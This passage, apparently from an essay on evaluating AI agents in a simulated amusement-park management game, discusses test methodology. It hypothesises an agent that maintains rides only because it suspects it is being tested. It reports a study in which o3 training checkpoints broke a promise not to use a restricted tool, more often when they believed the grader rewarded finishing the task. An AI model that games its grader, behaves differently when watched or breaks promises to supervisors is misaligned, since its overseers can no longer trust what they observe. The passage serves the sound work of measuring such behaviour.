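An agent told to maximise revenue might maintain its rides because it suspects the researchers are testing for neglect. It would then look trustworthy in the experiment but might behave differently in a park where it expected only revenue to count.

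In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's beliefs about what its grader and developer want affect its behavior. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented articles and textbooks. In one set, the automated grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Both copies then faced the same task, which they could finish only by using a restricted tool they had promised a supervisor not to use.

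The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), gives results for two stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. The earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the later version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap attributable to beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 points. Both models were unfinished, so the figures don't show how often a released model would behave this way.

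A park version of the test would use two copies of the agent. One would be trained on documents saying that graders of management games reward only money while park owners want lasting parks, and the other on documents saying the reverse. If the first copy left rides broken in 60% of runs and the second in 10%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. Stating the grader's preference in the instructions is less reliable, because a capable model may treat the statement as a test. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 did so and wrote its code the way the user preferred.

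This kind of training requires access to the model's weights or a developer willing to help. Without either, the researchers can at least avoid hints by leaving the health measures and the continuation out of the revenue group's instructions.

### From a simulated park to a real one

A simulator's rules for guest behavior and ride wear are themselves a proxy for real parks. In MAPs, repairing a ride costs the same share of its price every time it breaks, and accidents don't appear in the manual. Real rides can wear out in ways a mechanic can't reverse, and skipping an inspection can lead to an injury. MAPs may therefore understate the harm of neglect. It could also overstate the harm if real guests tolerate dirt better than simulated ones.

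Real data can make a simulator more realistic. Bansal and colleagues fitted hourly demand to a public dataset on fresh-food retail, took prices and storage lives from agricultural sources, and checked the rules with wholesalers. They still caution that their six businesses all follow one simulated way of working. They also kept only the 18 of 42 candidate tasks in which delayed effects measurably reduced profit. Selecting tasks this way makes sense for testing whether agents respond to such effects, but it means the results can't show how often the effects occur in ordinary businesses. A park experiment built around profitable neglect would have the same limitation.

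Some apparent sacrifices may depend on one unrealistic rule. An agent that sells a broken coaster at full resale price is exploiting a rule in MAPs, since a real buyer would probably inspect the ride first. The researchers could change the resale price, the breakdown rate and guests' reaction to dirt, and see whether the agent still neglects the park. They could also add the five practice maps to the three test maps, which Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues acknowledge may not be representative.

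A result that held across all these versions could show that an agent cuts maintenance when its score rewards doing so, but estimating what that would cost a particular park would require that park's repair records and attendance figures.
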